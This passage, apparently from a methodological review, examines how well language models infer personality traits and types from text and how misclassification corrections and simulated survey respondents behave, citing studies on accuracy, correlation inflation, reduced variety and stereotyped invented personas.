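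A gap of this size could come entirely from noise in the questionnaire. A domain score adds up 48 answers and a facet score only eight, so more of the random error cancels out in the domain score. Suppose a model's scores correlate .40 with people's true levels of both a domain and a facet, and that the reliability is .90 for the domain score and .70 for the facet score. The model's correlation would be .40 × √.90, or .38, with the domain score and .40 × √.70, or .33, with the facet score. The model would seem better at inferring broad traits even though it inferred both equally well.

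*BIG5-TPoT* (Le, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) used the same measures for traits and facets, so its results can be compared without conversion. It used 5,810 essays in which American students wrote whatever came to mind. The students also answered a 60-question questionnaire covering five traits with three facets each. The program gave more weight to sentences that resembled the questions about a particular trait or facet, and ignored sentences that had little to do with them.

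The team measured the average error on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 5 and the share of predictions within half a point of the right score. They also included a program that always guessed the average. The results are means across the five traits and the fifteen facets.

| | Always guessing the average | BIG5-TPoT |
|---|---|---|
| Traits: average error | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Facets: average error | 0.69 | 0.67 |
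| Traits: within half a point | 51% | 54% |
| Facets: within half a point | 42% | 44% |

Predictions were close enough 54% of the time for traits and 44% of the time for facets, mostly because people differ less on an average of twelve answers (a trait) than on an average of four (a facet). A program that did not read the essays had almost the same advantage on traits, and its errors showed about 96% of the difference between traits and facets.

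The text itself helped only slightly more with traits, reducing the error by 3.8% for traits and 2.4% for facets. If a model makes the best use of scores that correlate *r* with the self-reports, its error is √(1 − *r*²) times the error of guessing the average. The reductions therefore correspond to correlations of about .27 for traits and .22 for facets, again a gap of about .05.

Le and colleagues also trained the program to predict the answer to each of the 60 questions and then averaged the answers into trait scores. The trait error was 0.54 whether the program had learned from traits, facets or single questions. A researcher can therefore predict facets or single answers and average them later without losing accuracy on the broad traits.

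Averaging over only a few questions may not help. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, recorded 555 interviews and scored 518 of them. These interviews also gave the weak results in the later studies. Using separate prompts, three models predicted each person's answers to the ten questions, two per trait, and their scores on the five traits.

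The highest correlation for a single question was .27, for "tends to be lazy". The highest for a trait was .25, for conscientiousness, where laziness lowers the score. No other trait had a correlation above .15. All three models had negative correlations on two questions, about artistic interests and being outgoing.

However, the broad trait scores were more consistent than the scores for single questions. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times and measured how well the runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from .61 to .93 for single questions and from .81 to 1.00 for traits, but the trait scores were still not accurate.

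### The choice of trait

Differences between traits can be much larger than the difference between broad and narrow scores. In the St. Louis interviews, the correlation was .60 for openness and .15 for neuroticism, a gap nine times the average gap between domains and facets. Arumugam and colleagues tried four other methods, and none could predict neuroticism from these interviews.

Neuroticism is not always hard to predict. In the student essays it was the easiest trait, with an error 6.7% lower than guessing the average would give, compared with 2.0% lower for agreeableness. An earlier study of the same St. Louis interviews also found neuroticism and extraversion the easiest to predict. That study fine-tuned its language model on the personality scores, while Arumugam and colleagues left theirs unchanged, and the two teams tested their models differently. Either difference could explain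 why the results disagree, so a result for one trait may not hold for another kind of text or another method.

The model's accuracy also differed between facets of the same domain. Going by the questionnaire's standard numbering, the agreeableness facet predicted best in *FACET* was trust, with an AUC of .714, and the worst was modesty, at .557, which was close to guessing. These figures correspond to correlations of about .47 and .13. The correlation for agreeableness as a whole was .27, so the model predicted trust better than the broad trait that contains it.

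Some of this is luck, since the best of six results usually looks better than it really is, and Arumugam and colleagues tested their model on only one split of the data. But the student essays show the same pattern over ten splits. The program reduced the error by 3.3% for openness, compared with 4.8% for aesthetic sensitivity and 0.6% for creative imagination, which are both facets of openness. Among the facets of extraversion, it reduced the error by 4.4% for energy level but was no better than guessing the average for assertiveness.

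## Estimating a population's mix of types from imperfect guesses

Survey researchers often need to know how many people in a group are N types, but not which ones. That count can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong, because opposite mistakes cancel out. If a model mistakes 50 N types for S types and 50 S types for N types, it is wrong about 100 people, but its count of N types is exactly right. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a program labels only 77% of cases correctly and still produces a nearly perfect count.

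The mistakes cancel only if there are equally many in each direction. A method can therefore classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still be hugely biased about the share in each category, as Hopkins and King (2010) warned in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*.

### How raw counts go wrong

Suppose that 30% of a population are N types and that a model judges S/N correctly 60% of the time, whichever letter a person has. A model whose scores correlate about .30 with self-reports has roughly this accuracy. For 1,000 people, the expected results are:

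| | Model answers N | Model answers S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| N types | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| S types | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

A table like this, which compares true categories with predicted ones, is called a **confusion matrix**. Counting the model's answers gives 46% N types instead of the true 30%. The model was equally accurate on both letters, but there were more S types, so it mislabeled more S types as N than N types as S.

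*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. Let *q*₁ be the share of N types that the model correctly labels, and *q*₀ the share of S types that it correctly labels. The raw count of N types is right only when their true share is (1 − *q*₀) / ((1 − *q*₀) + (1 − *q*₁)). The count is too high when the true share is below this value and too low when it is above.

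Raw counts shift from the true mix towards the model's balance point. With 60% accuracy on both letters, the balance point is 50%. A model that recognised 90% of N types but only 30% of S types would have a balance point of 87.5%, and it would label 76% of this population as N types.

Raw counting also understates the differences between populations. If a second population had 50% N types, the raw counts would be 50% for it and 46% for the first, so a real difference of 20 points would look like 4.

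For whole types, the raw counts are even less informative. If the model judges each of the four letters correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would label 13% of an all-ISFJ group as ISFJ (0.6⁴) and 2.6% of an all-ENTP group as ISFJ (0.4⁴). The share it labels ISFJ in any other group would fall between those two figures.

### Correcting the count

If researchers know how often the model makes each kind of mistake, they can work backwards from the raw count. The standard method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed how to estimate the number of people with a disease from an imperfect test. The model's N answers come from the N types it recognises and the S types it gets wrong. If θ is the true share of N types, the raw share *p* is:

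*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the **Rogan–Gladen estimator**:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.46 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.2, or 30%.

The denominator is the rate at which the model answers N for N types minus the rate at which it answers N for S types, here 60% minus 40%. If the model only guesses, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable well before the denominator reaches zero.

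Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the random error by five. With 400 people, the standard error of the raw share is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 400), or about 2.5 points. After the correction it is about 12.5 points, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 6% to 54%. Reducing the corrected standard error to 2.5 points would take 10,000 people. For estimating the share of N types, 400 guesses of this quality are about as precise as test results from 14 people.

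Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats the 400 guesses as independent. If a model gives the same answer to everyone with a similar profile, as Doubao probably did within each demographic cluster, its errors are correlated and less likely to cancel out.

The correction can also produce impossible results. In a smaller sample, a raw share of 38% could easily come up by chance, and the formula would turn it into −10%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists the usual fixes, such as limiting the estimates to between 0 and 1 and rescaling them, or finding the valid set of shares that best fits the data.

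#### The cost of measuring the error rates

So far the example has assumed that *q*₁ and *q*₀ are exactly 60%. In practice, researchers have to estimate them from people who have taken a test, and Lee and colleagues' formula for the standard error includes this extra uncertainty. With 400 guesses and 200 tested people, the standard error rises to about 21 points. Counting the N types among the 200 tested people would give a standard error of 3.2 points without a language model.

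Lee and colleagues worked out when the model's guesses are worth using. Even with unlimited guesses, a model that is equally accurate on both letters gives a better estimate than a simple count of the tested people only if its accuracy is above about 85%. By the earlier conversion formula, that requires a correlation of about .90 with the self-reports, twice the .44 that the best chatbot reached. The team also had seven language models predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of comparisons, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

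#### Prediction-powered inference

**Prediction-powered inference** (PPI), a newer method, takes the raw share for the whole population and subtracts the model's average error on the tested people, so it doesn't need separate error rates. If the model answered N for 46% of the tested people and 30% of them tested as N, it overcounted by 16 points, so a raw share of 46% for the population becomes 30%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the share among the tested people and adjusts it using the model's guesses, which get more weight the more informative they are.

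Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The team also had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which chatbot answers people preferred, and used 10% of the human votes to correct the predictions. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for the share of people who preferred a given chatbot were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, out of a possible 100, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

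PPI++ does better mostly because it gives little weight to weak guesses. In the example with 30% N types, the guesses would get a weight of at most 17%. Adding an unlimited number of them to the results from the 200 tested people would reduce the standard error only from 3.24 to 3.19 points. If the guesses were 84% accurate, they would reduce it by about a quarter.

### Why finer categories are harder

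The same correction works for more than two categories. The error rates form a confusion matrix **C**, where each entry is the share of people in one true category whom the model assigns to a given category. If **p** lists the raw shares and **π** the true shares, then **p** = **Cπ**, so **π** = **C**⁻¹**p**. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved that this estimate approaches the true shares as the samples grow, even if the model is inaccurate. But it requires examples of every category, and **C** must be invertible.

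The number of error rates grows quickly with the number of categories. The shares for each true category add up to 100%, so a matrix with *k* categories has *k*(*k* − 1) free entries, or 12 for the four roles and 240 for the sixteen types. Researchers must estimate all of them from people whose types they know, and some types are rare. In the forum collection that Kong and Sokolova used, the four types beginning with ES had about 80 people in total, or around 20 per type from which to estimate 15 error rates.

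Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 conference papers into six review-score categories. The judge avoided the extremes, so it rated 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250. A correction based on 200 labelled papers brought the estimate down to 265 but made its standard error about five times as large. The team suggests merging rarely used categories when there are too few labelled cases.

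Labelling more people would not solve the noise problem. The table below shows the standard error of one category's estimated share with 400 people, assuming that researchers know the matrix exactly, the model judges each letter correctly 60% of the time, and all categories are equally common.

| Categories | Free entries in the matrix | Raw count | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and N | 2 | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
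| Four roles | 12 | 2.2 points | 16 points |
| Sixteen types | 240 | 1.2 points | 211 points |

An estimate with a standard error of 211 percentage points is useless for a share that must lie between 0% and 100%. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 4.5 million people.

A type's share depends on how the letters combine. Suppose N goes with T, and S with F, more often than chance would produce, so that 60% of people have one of these two pairings and 40% have one of the others. At 60% accuracy per letter, the model gets both letters right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Either way, the person stays on the same side of the split, so the model places only 52% of people on the correct side, and the real difference of 20 points shrinks to 0.8. Each letter cuts the difference to a fifth, and correcting for that multiplies the noise by five. In the worst case, the noise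 grows 25-fold for a pattern that involves two letters and 625-fold for one that involves all four.

Roles avoid most of this loss because T/F matters only among N types and J/P only among S types. But the 16 points in the table also depend on an even split in the letters that each role leaves out. For example, if the model mistakes an INTJ for an S type, it will probably label them a Sentinel, because it gets the J right more often than not, while it will probably label an INTP an Explorer. The error rates for Analysts therefore depend on how many of them are J types, even though J/P isn't part of the role.

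For some models, no sample is large enough to estimate the mix accurately. If a model can't tell two categories apart, their columns in the matrix are the same, and Lipton and colleagues point out that the method is then invalid. GLM-4-air comes close to this because it did no better than chance at picking the type within a role. Its guesses might still be good enough to estimate the mix of roles, but probably not the mix of types within them.

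### Why the labels must come from people

The correction removes the difference between the model's guesses and the labels used to measure its errors. If another model made those labels, the result is an estimate of the mix of types that the other model would have assigned.

Suppose 30% of a population is N. A model judges S/N correctly for 60% of people but agrees with another model's labels 84% of the time, the rate implied by a 70% match on roles. If the raw share of N is 46%, correcting it with the 84% rate gives (0.46 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.84 − 1), or 44%, which is the share of N among the other model's labels. The standard error would be under 4 points, so the estimate would look precise even though it is 14 points too high.

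*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) makes the same argument about classifying political events. If the labels capture the wrong concept, neither a more accurate model nor a correction such as PPI can remove the resulting bias. Gemini's labels may have this problem, since they came from people's opinions, not a test.

Self-report labels are imperfect too, since they can change on a retest. But researchers who use them know they are estimating the share of people who would get each result on that questionnaire. The measured error rates already include random changes between sittings, so these changes don't bias the estimate as long as they are equally common in the population where researchers apply the correction.

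### Applying a correction to a new population

Researchers often want to measure a model's error rates once, on people who took a personality test, and then apply them to people who didn't. Whether this works depends on how the two groups differ. In the table below, 30% of the tested group are N types, and the model correctly identifies 60% of the people with each letter. The second population has more N types. The third has the same mix as the tested group, but the model recognises 70% of its N types.

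| Method | Same population (true share 30%) | More N types (true share 50%) | N types easier to recognise (true share 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| PPI | 30% | 34% | 33% |
| PPI++ | 30% | 31% | 31% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it still works when only the mix changes. PPI assumes that the average error stays the same, but that error depends on the mix. PPI++ looks accurate in the third population only because it gives weak guesses so little weight that it mostly repeats the share among the tested people. *Comparing correction methods to reduce misclassification bias* found that the calibration estimator, which is nearly identical to PPI++, worked best in most applications in official statistics. That is a good reason to use this kind of correction when the tested people are a random sample of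 the population, but not when they come from a different population.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator does badly when the error rates change. A rise of ten points in the share of N types that the model recognises moved the estimate by 15 points. Such changes are likely if the model works from profiles. Lipton and colleagues say that the method's main assumption, that people in the same category look alike in both populations, suits cases where the category causes the evidence, as a disease causes symptoms. Personality may likewise affect how people write, but it doesn't determine their age or country of birth. A model that associates N with young graduates would make different mistakes in a retirement town than on a campus, even if both had the same share of N types.

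The measured error rates can also depend on how researchers choose the people they test the model on. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses language-model labels to estimate how much content breaks a platform's rules, warns that error rates from examples chosen for convenience can be misleading if the model errs more on some kinds of content. Members of a personality forum would be a sample chosen for convenience.

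Researchers who use language models as judges already rely on this kind of transfer. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different peer reviews were similar. It correctly classified 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the others in a labelled set of 164, so the Rogan–Gladen correction made the estimates only about 20% noisier. The team then applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, some of which compared two human reviewers. The labelled set had no such pairs, and the team calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

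Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, on a task similar to the World Values Survey. They counted how often party manifestos and news articles appealed to each of 19 human values, and compared the counts with labels from human experts. Their main program's error rates differed between the two kinds of text. It wrongly detected a concern for the welfare of others in 8.1% of manifesto sentences that lacked it, but in only 2.8% of such news sentences. Corrections that used the same error rates for both inflated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. Raw counts from a small language model, Gemma-2-9B, were even worse, ranging from 54% too low to 86% too high.

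The most accurate comparisons came from correcting each group with its own labelled documents. This method detected 86% of the clear differences between texts in nine languages, while counting alone detected 49%. About 20 labelled documents per group were enough to beat counting on the clearest differences. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) used PPI in the same way, correcting its estimate for each political camp with labelled tweets from that camp only. To do the same for personality types, a researcher would give a test to a random sample of people from each group being compared.

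## What uneven accuracy means for simulated respondents

To correct a count of personality types, researchers need test results from real people, but they usually simulate surveys to avoid questioning them. They also seldom want the types themselves, so a wrong type matters only if it leads to a wrong survey answer.

A simulation can include a person's personality in three ways. The model can guess it from a profile, as MARK does. A researcher can give the model the person's answers to a personality test. Or the model can read an interview with the person and infer their personality from it. The model then answers new questions as it expects that person would.

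Inferring a trait from text and then an answer from the trait loses information at each step. If a guess correlates *r*₁ with a trait, the trait correlates *r*₂ with an answer, and nothing else connects the guess to the answer, the guess correlates *r*₁ × *r*₂ with the answer. In Ferretti and colleagues' data, predictions from a Big Five test correlated .23 with facts about people's lives. A model's guesses from social media posts typically correlate .30 with such a test, so they would correlate about .07 (.30 × .23) with those facts. By the earlier conversion formula, the test would put 57% of people on the correct side of the median for one of these facts, and the model's guesses would put 52% there, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Attitudes may depend on personality more than those facts do, but even a much better personality guess may barely change the simulated answers.

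### The swap test

Liu and colleagues tested how much the type mattered by running MARK on the same 400 Americans with the type the model had guessed, a random type, and a label generated by Gemini. The score is the share of each person's real survey answers that the simulation reproduced exactly.

| Model | With its own guess | With the model-made label |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-air | 33.69% | 33.66% |
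| Doubao | 46.98% | 46.90% |

On average, the model-made labels made no difference, even though Gemini had access to the real answers, which should have given the labels an advantage. Random types did about as well, and Doubao's accuracy stayed near 47% under all three conditions.

GLM-4-air's almost exact tie is partly a coincidence. The model-made labels raised its accuracy in 14 of the 20 demographic clusters, by up to 6 points, but in one cluster accuracy fell from 33% to 14%. Without that cluster, the labels would have helped by about one point. The fall may have little to do with personality, since GLM-4-air also scored below 9% there with each of the three simpler baseline prompts.

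Doubao's results are easier to interpret. In four clusters it had guessed the wrong role for all 20 people. Giving it Gemini's types changed everyone's role in those clusters, yet accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on average. Doubao's highest accuracy in any cluster, 57%, was in one of these four.

Liu and colleagues read the test as evidence of robustness. They argue that MARK copes with an uncertain personality because it works with groups of similar people, weighs the answers of several mental functions and takes stress into account. But the results could equally mean that the type carried little information about the answers. A robust system does well with the right type and loses little with a wrong one. Here even the best available type didn't help, so a wrong one had no benefit to remove. This weakens the paper's claim that MARK succeeds because it models personality.

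MARK beat its baselines, which gave the model demographic facts and, in some cases, the person's ideology and a few of their other opinions.

| Model | Best baseline | MARK |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-air | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 38.1% |
| Doubao | 31.5% | 47.0% |

However, on a smaller set of 20 Chinese respondents, GLM-4-air scored lower with MARK (about 31%) than with the baseline that included three of the person's own opinions (35%).

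If the type doesn't explain the gain, some other part of the procedure must. One possibility is the four weighted drafts, which the model writes even when the type is random. When the team let GLM-4-air use only one function, its accuracy dropped from 34% to about 16%. Accuracy was nearly the same with the dominant function (16.3%) as with the weakest (15.7%), although the dominant function is supposed to describe the person best. Four drafts from any four viewpoints might have worked as well, but the team didn't test this.

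Runs with equal accuracy can still give different answers, since changing the type could correct some answers and make others wrong. That would be a serious problem for anyone comparing types, because the differences between simulated ISFJs and simulated ESTPs would reflect what the model associates with each type rather than how real people differ.

### Right about people or right about the population

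**Individual-level accuracy** is how often a simulation is right about a particular person. **Population-level match** is how closely the spread of simulated answers resembles the real spread. Improving one can make the other worse.

Suppose that 70% of a group would answer yes to a question, and the model has no idea which 70%.

| Method | Right about individuals | Simulated share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
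| Answer yes for everyone | 70% | 100% |
| Answer yes for a random 70% | 58% | 70% |

If 70% of a group would answer yes to a question, a simulation that answers yes for everyone is right about 70% of people but misses everyone who would answer no. A simulation that answers yes for a random 70% of people reproduces the group's 70/30 split, but is right about only 58% of them on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). So a single accuracy figure can't show whether a simulation is fit for a given purpose.

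Models tend to predict individuals' answers poorly when they have only demographic facts. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had models answer as each of 5,000 respondents from an international survey programme. Most of the models got between 33% and 39% of answers right. The best got 38.5%, about a fifth of the way from random guessing (22%) to a perfect score. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because giving everyone the most popular answer would beat it. Letting two of the models reason first added less than one percentage point. On questions about religion and inequality, accuracy was generally lower for African respondents than for Europeans and North Americans.

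Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), Jia, Sharma and colleagues ran a stricter test with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the models information collected before 2023 about 500 members of a Dutch panel, who answer surveys year after year, and had the models predict their 2023 answers. This table shows results for the panel's regular questionnaires. The column without personal information comes from GPT-5.4 and the other two from Gemini 3 Flash.

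| Measure | No personal information | 34 background facts | Facts, a summary of past answers, and the most relevant past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matched exactly | 47.8% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Distance from the real spread of answers (0 = identical) | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.301 |
| Agreement with real groupings of people (0 = chance, 1 = identical) | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All the information the model had about a person raised its accuracy by less than six points, but it cut the distance between the simulated and real spreads of answers by 43%. The simulations did best on subjects such as family, politics and religion, and worse on leisure, personality and social life, where answers depend more on personal experience.

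The last row of the table matters most for personality types. Jia and colleagues grouped the real people by their answers, then grouped the simulated people the same way. The two sets of groups had almost nothing in common. Of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, only one scored clearly above chance, at 0.133. A researcher looking for types of people in the simulated data would find types that don't exist in the panel.

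Which method best matches a population can also depend on the measure used. By one measure of distance in Liu and colleagues' study, MARK came closer to the American population than a prompt that named only the country. By another, which counts how far answers would have to move along the scale, the country prompt came two to five times closer than MARK.

### What interviews and longer profiles add

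A model learns more about someone's personality from an interview than from a profile. In *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) wrote 32 questions to bring out Big Five traits, such as one about a time the person was inspired by art. They interviewed 357 people for about 34 minutes each. Seven models then read the transcripts and filled in a 60-question Big Five test as the interviewee. The models' answers correlated .43 to .52 on average with the people's own. In an earlier trial of the interview with other participants, doctoral students who read the transcripts reached .36.

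Su, Liu and Hu found that knowing someone's traits helped little in predicting their decisions (*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, 2026). A model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then chose what they would do in 25 dilemmas, many adapted from moral psychology experiments, and GPT-5 predicted their choices.

| What GPT-5 had to go on | Accuracy |
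|---|---|
| The whole interview | 40.0% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| No model, just the other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

The study had only 46 people, so it could have missed a small benefit from the interview, but its results rule out a gain of more than about three points.

To find the cause of the errors, the team had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. In a separate check, it read the transcripts without seeing any choices or predictions. It found relevant material for about half the dilemmas, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only 9 of 782 cases. Choosing the option that the material favoured was right 35% of the time, compared with 48% for following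 the majority in the same cases. These checks relied on a model's judgement, though a second model from a different company reached similar conclusions.

The same interviews did improve guesses about personality types. GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's MBTI type, and one of them was right for 33% of people when it read only the ten main answers and for 54% when the follow-up questions were added. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 39 points. Some participants had also named two types themselves, which made a match easier. But better guesses at type did not bring better predictions of what people would do. Knowing that someone is both loyal and honest doesn't settle what they will do when a friend asks them to lie.

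This doesn't contradict earlier successes with interviews, because reporting an attitude and choosing between two obligations are different tasks. Su and colleagues note that agents based on two-hour interviews have reproduced people's survey answers at a large fraction of the rate at which those people repeated them.

Others expect the problem to shrink as profiles get longer. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, had a model expand census-style facts into detailed life stories and then take a Big Five test as each invented person. With more detail, the simulated personalities became more stable and easier to tell apart, and their changes with age looked more like those of real populations, although each addition helped less than the one before. But invented people have no real answers to compare with, so the study could only test whether the personalities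 were believable. Su and colleagues cite several less encouraging studies of real people, in which longer profiles mostly helped models reproduce the average answer to each question and did little to help them capture how individuals differ.

### Links between traits

Some researchers care less about individuals than about how traits go together, for instance whether anxious people find uncertainty harder to bear. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could reproduce such patterns, using data from 816 Chinese participants. Each participant had answered 20 Big Five questions and nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, resilience and coping. Models from seven companies were given only the 20 answers and filled in the other questionnaires as that participant.

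The team then compared the correlations between questionnaires in the simulated data with those in the real data and found very similar patterns. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the real correlations explained 92% of the variation in the simulated ones, compared with 52% for a program that matched questions by the similarity of their wording.

However, the models exaggerated the links. The slope between simulated and real correlations was 1.42, so a real correlation of .30 came out at about .43. Every model the team tested had a slope above 1.

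Liu, Lu and colleagues argue that the models filter out the noise that arises when people misread questions or lose concentration, which weakens the correlations between their answers. The simulated answers had an average internal consistency of .87, compared with .75 for people's answers. When the team kept only the 309 people who had not rushed, the correlations between people's answers also became stronger, but only by a factor of 1.08.

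Noise probably explains only part of the effect. If two questionnaires each have a reliability of .75, the measured correlation is 75% of the true one, so removing all the noise would multiply it by 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. At the models' own consistency of .87, the factor would be 1.16. Both factors are smaller than the slope of 1.41 among the nine simulated questionnaires.

The rest may come from how little information the models had. Suppose neuroticism correlates .6 with both stress and pessimism and is the only thing that connects them. In real people, stress and pessimism would then correlate .36. A model that predicts both from neuroticism alone would make them correlate perfectly, because it leaves out everything else that makes people stressed or pessimistic.

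A simulation that exaggerates correlations would mislead researchers who used it to plan a study. Detecting a correlation of .20 with the usual 80% probability takes about 194 people. If the simulation inflated that correlation to .28, the researchers would recruit about half as many people and have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

The models again did better with broad traits than with single questions. Liu, Lu and colleagues had other models read the written reasoning and list the Big Five answers behind each prediction. They compared these lists with the answers that mattered most to a statistical program trained on the real data. The correlation was .98 for the weight given to each of the five broad traits, but .21 for single questions within a trait.

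The abstract concludes that models can "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits", but the main evidence concerns correlations across all 816 people. A model can get these correlations right while being wrong about most individuals. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that simulated answers can look statistically similar to real ones and still lead a researcher to different conclusions. The paper describes its own simulations as tools for exploration, not as a replacement for surveys.

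### Personas with distorted backgrounds

MARK goes from a person's background to their personality. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *The Personality Trap*. They gave five models, all from 2024 or earlier, 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to fit each one, including age, gender, race, religion and politics. GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires, so the answers did not come from real people.

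The invented people were mostly young, white and well educated, and lived in large American cities. Their average age was about 30, and none were Muslim or Jewish. GPT-4o made 99% of its people white. All five models received the same questionnaires, yet GPT-3.5 made 91% of its people women and the smallest Llama model made all of its people men.

Amidei and colleagues then altered the questionnaires to give the highest possible score on psychoticism, a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 3% to 99% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 30% to 94% for GPT-4o. The researchers know of no evidence linking psychoticism to being LGBTQ+ in real people, and they warn that the models' association could present LGBTQ+ people as disordered.

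A check of personality alone would have missed this, because when the invented people took the same questionnaire again, their scores were mostly close to the originals. A simulated population can therefore have the right mix of traits but the wrong demographics. The same associations could also distort a simulation that starts from demographic facts, since a model that links a trait with a group can infer either one from the other.

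One alternative is to describe people's values instead of their personality. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) took real respondents' answers to World Values Survey questions on subjects such as religion, authority and family, and turned each answer into a short description. They had twelve models answer other questions from the survey as people with these values, then averaged the results for each of ten countries.

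For most combinations of model and country, this method came closer to the real average answers than prompts that gave a country or a demographic profile. The gains were largest for countries that models usually represent badly, such as Ghana. Values are closer to survey answers than personality is, so the second step of the simulation loses less information. But the method needs survey answers from the country being simulated, and the test questions came from the same survey. Abels and colleagues caution that more accurate averages do not imply accurate predictions about individuals.

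### Simulated people are too alike

Real people with the same age, job and religion disagree about many things, but simulated people disagree much less. In SocioBench, most models gave the popular answers more often than people did, though one, Qwen3-32B, spread its answers more evenly. Abels and colleagues found that simulated answers were far less varied than real ones in every approach they tried. Their value descriptions increased the variety, but a large gap remained. Su and colleagues cite a study in which "digital twins", simulations of specific people, had the same problem.

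Some of this follows from trying to be right about individuals. A guesser who is unsure about someone does best by staying near the average. If the best possible guesses correlate *r* with people's real scores, the standard deviation of the guesses is *r* times that of the scores. The best-performing chatbot's correlation was .44, and the best possible guesses at that level would vary less than half as much as the real scores.

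Too little variety among simulated respondents distorts comparisons between groups, because researchers often express a difference between two averages in standard deviations. If the simulated spread is half the real one, a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small, appears as 0.4. Rare opinions can also disappear, which matters a great deal for a study of minorities.

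Abels and colleagues correct the spread with a formula that keeps the average answer fixed. A model gives each possible answer *k*, with value *r*ₖ on the scale, a probability *p*ₖ. The corrected probabilities are:

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(*β**r*ₖ)

Raising the temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution. That alone would usually pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so the method sets *β* to move it back. Here is an invented example with a four-point scale and *T* = 2.

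| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 5.0% | 80.0% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 2.12 |
| Higher temperature only | 13.8% | 55.2% | 22.3% | 8.7% | 2.26 |
| Corrected | 18.1% | 57.6% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 2.12 |

The corrected answers have the same average and more than twice the variance. In the study, the correction brought the spread much closer to that of real people. Abels and colleagues set the temperature using real answers to other questions, so the method still depends on a survey. It also provides no new information about who holds the rarer opinions.

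Better source material also helps. Wang, Zou and colleagues compared their interviews with two simpler ways of creating simulated people, one based on short chat profiles and the other on adjectives for a single trait. The interviews produced a much more human-like variety of personalities with all seven models.

### Which uses the evidence supports, and what to check first

Comparisons between broad groups have the best support if researchers already know who belongs to which group, as they do with country, age and religion. When a model has guessed people's roles, researchers can't be sure who belongs where, so comparing simulated Sentinels with simulated Diplomats is riskier than comparing simulated respondents from Ghana and Japan.

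The first check should be to ask real people from each group a few of the same questions and see whether the simulation reproduces the difference between the groups. Accurate averages don't guarantee this. If 52% of one group and 48% of another agree with a statement, a simulation that gives 49% and 51% is within three points for both but reverses their order. Jia and colleagues' results suggest including some questions on which people disagree widely, since simulations do best where nearly everyone gives the same answer. Researchers can also use the real answers to correct any error the check finds, as with counts of types.

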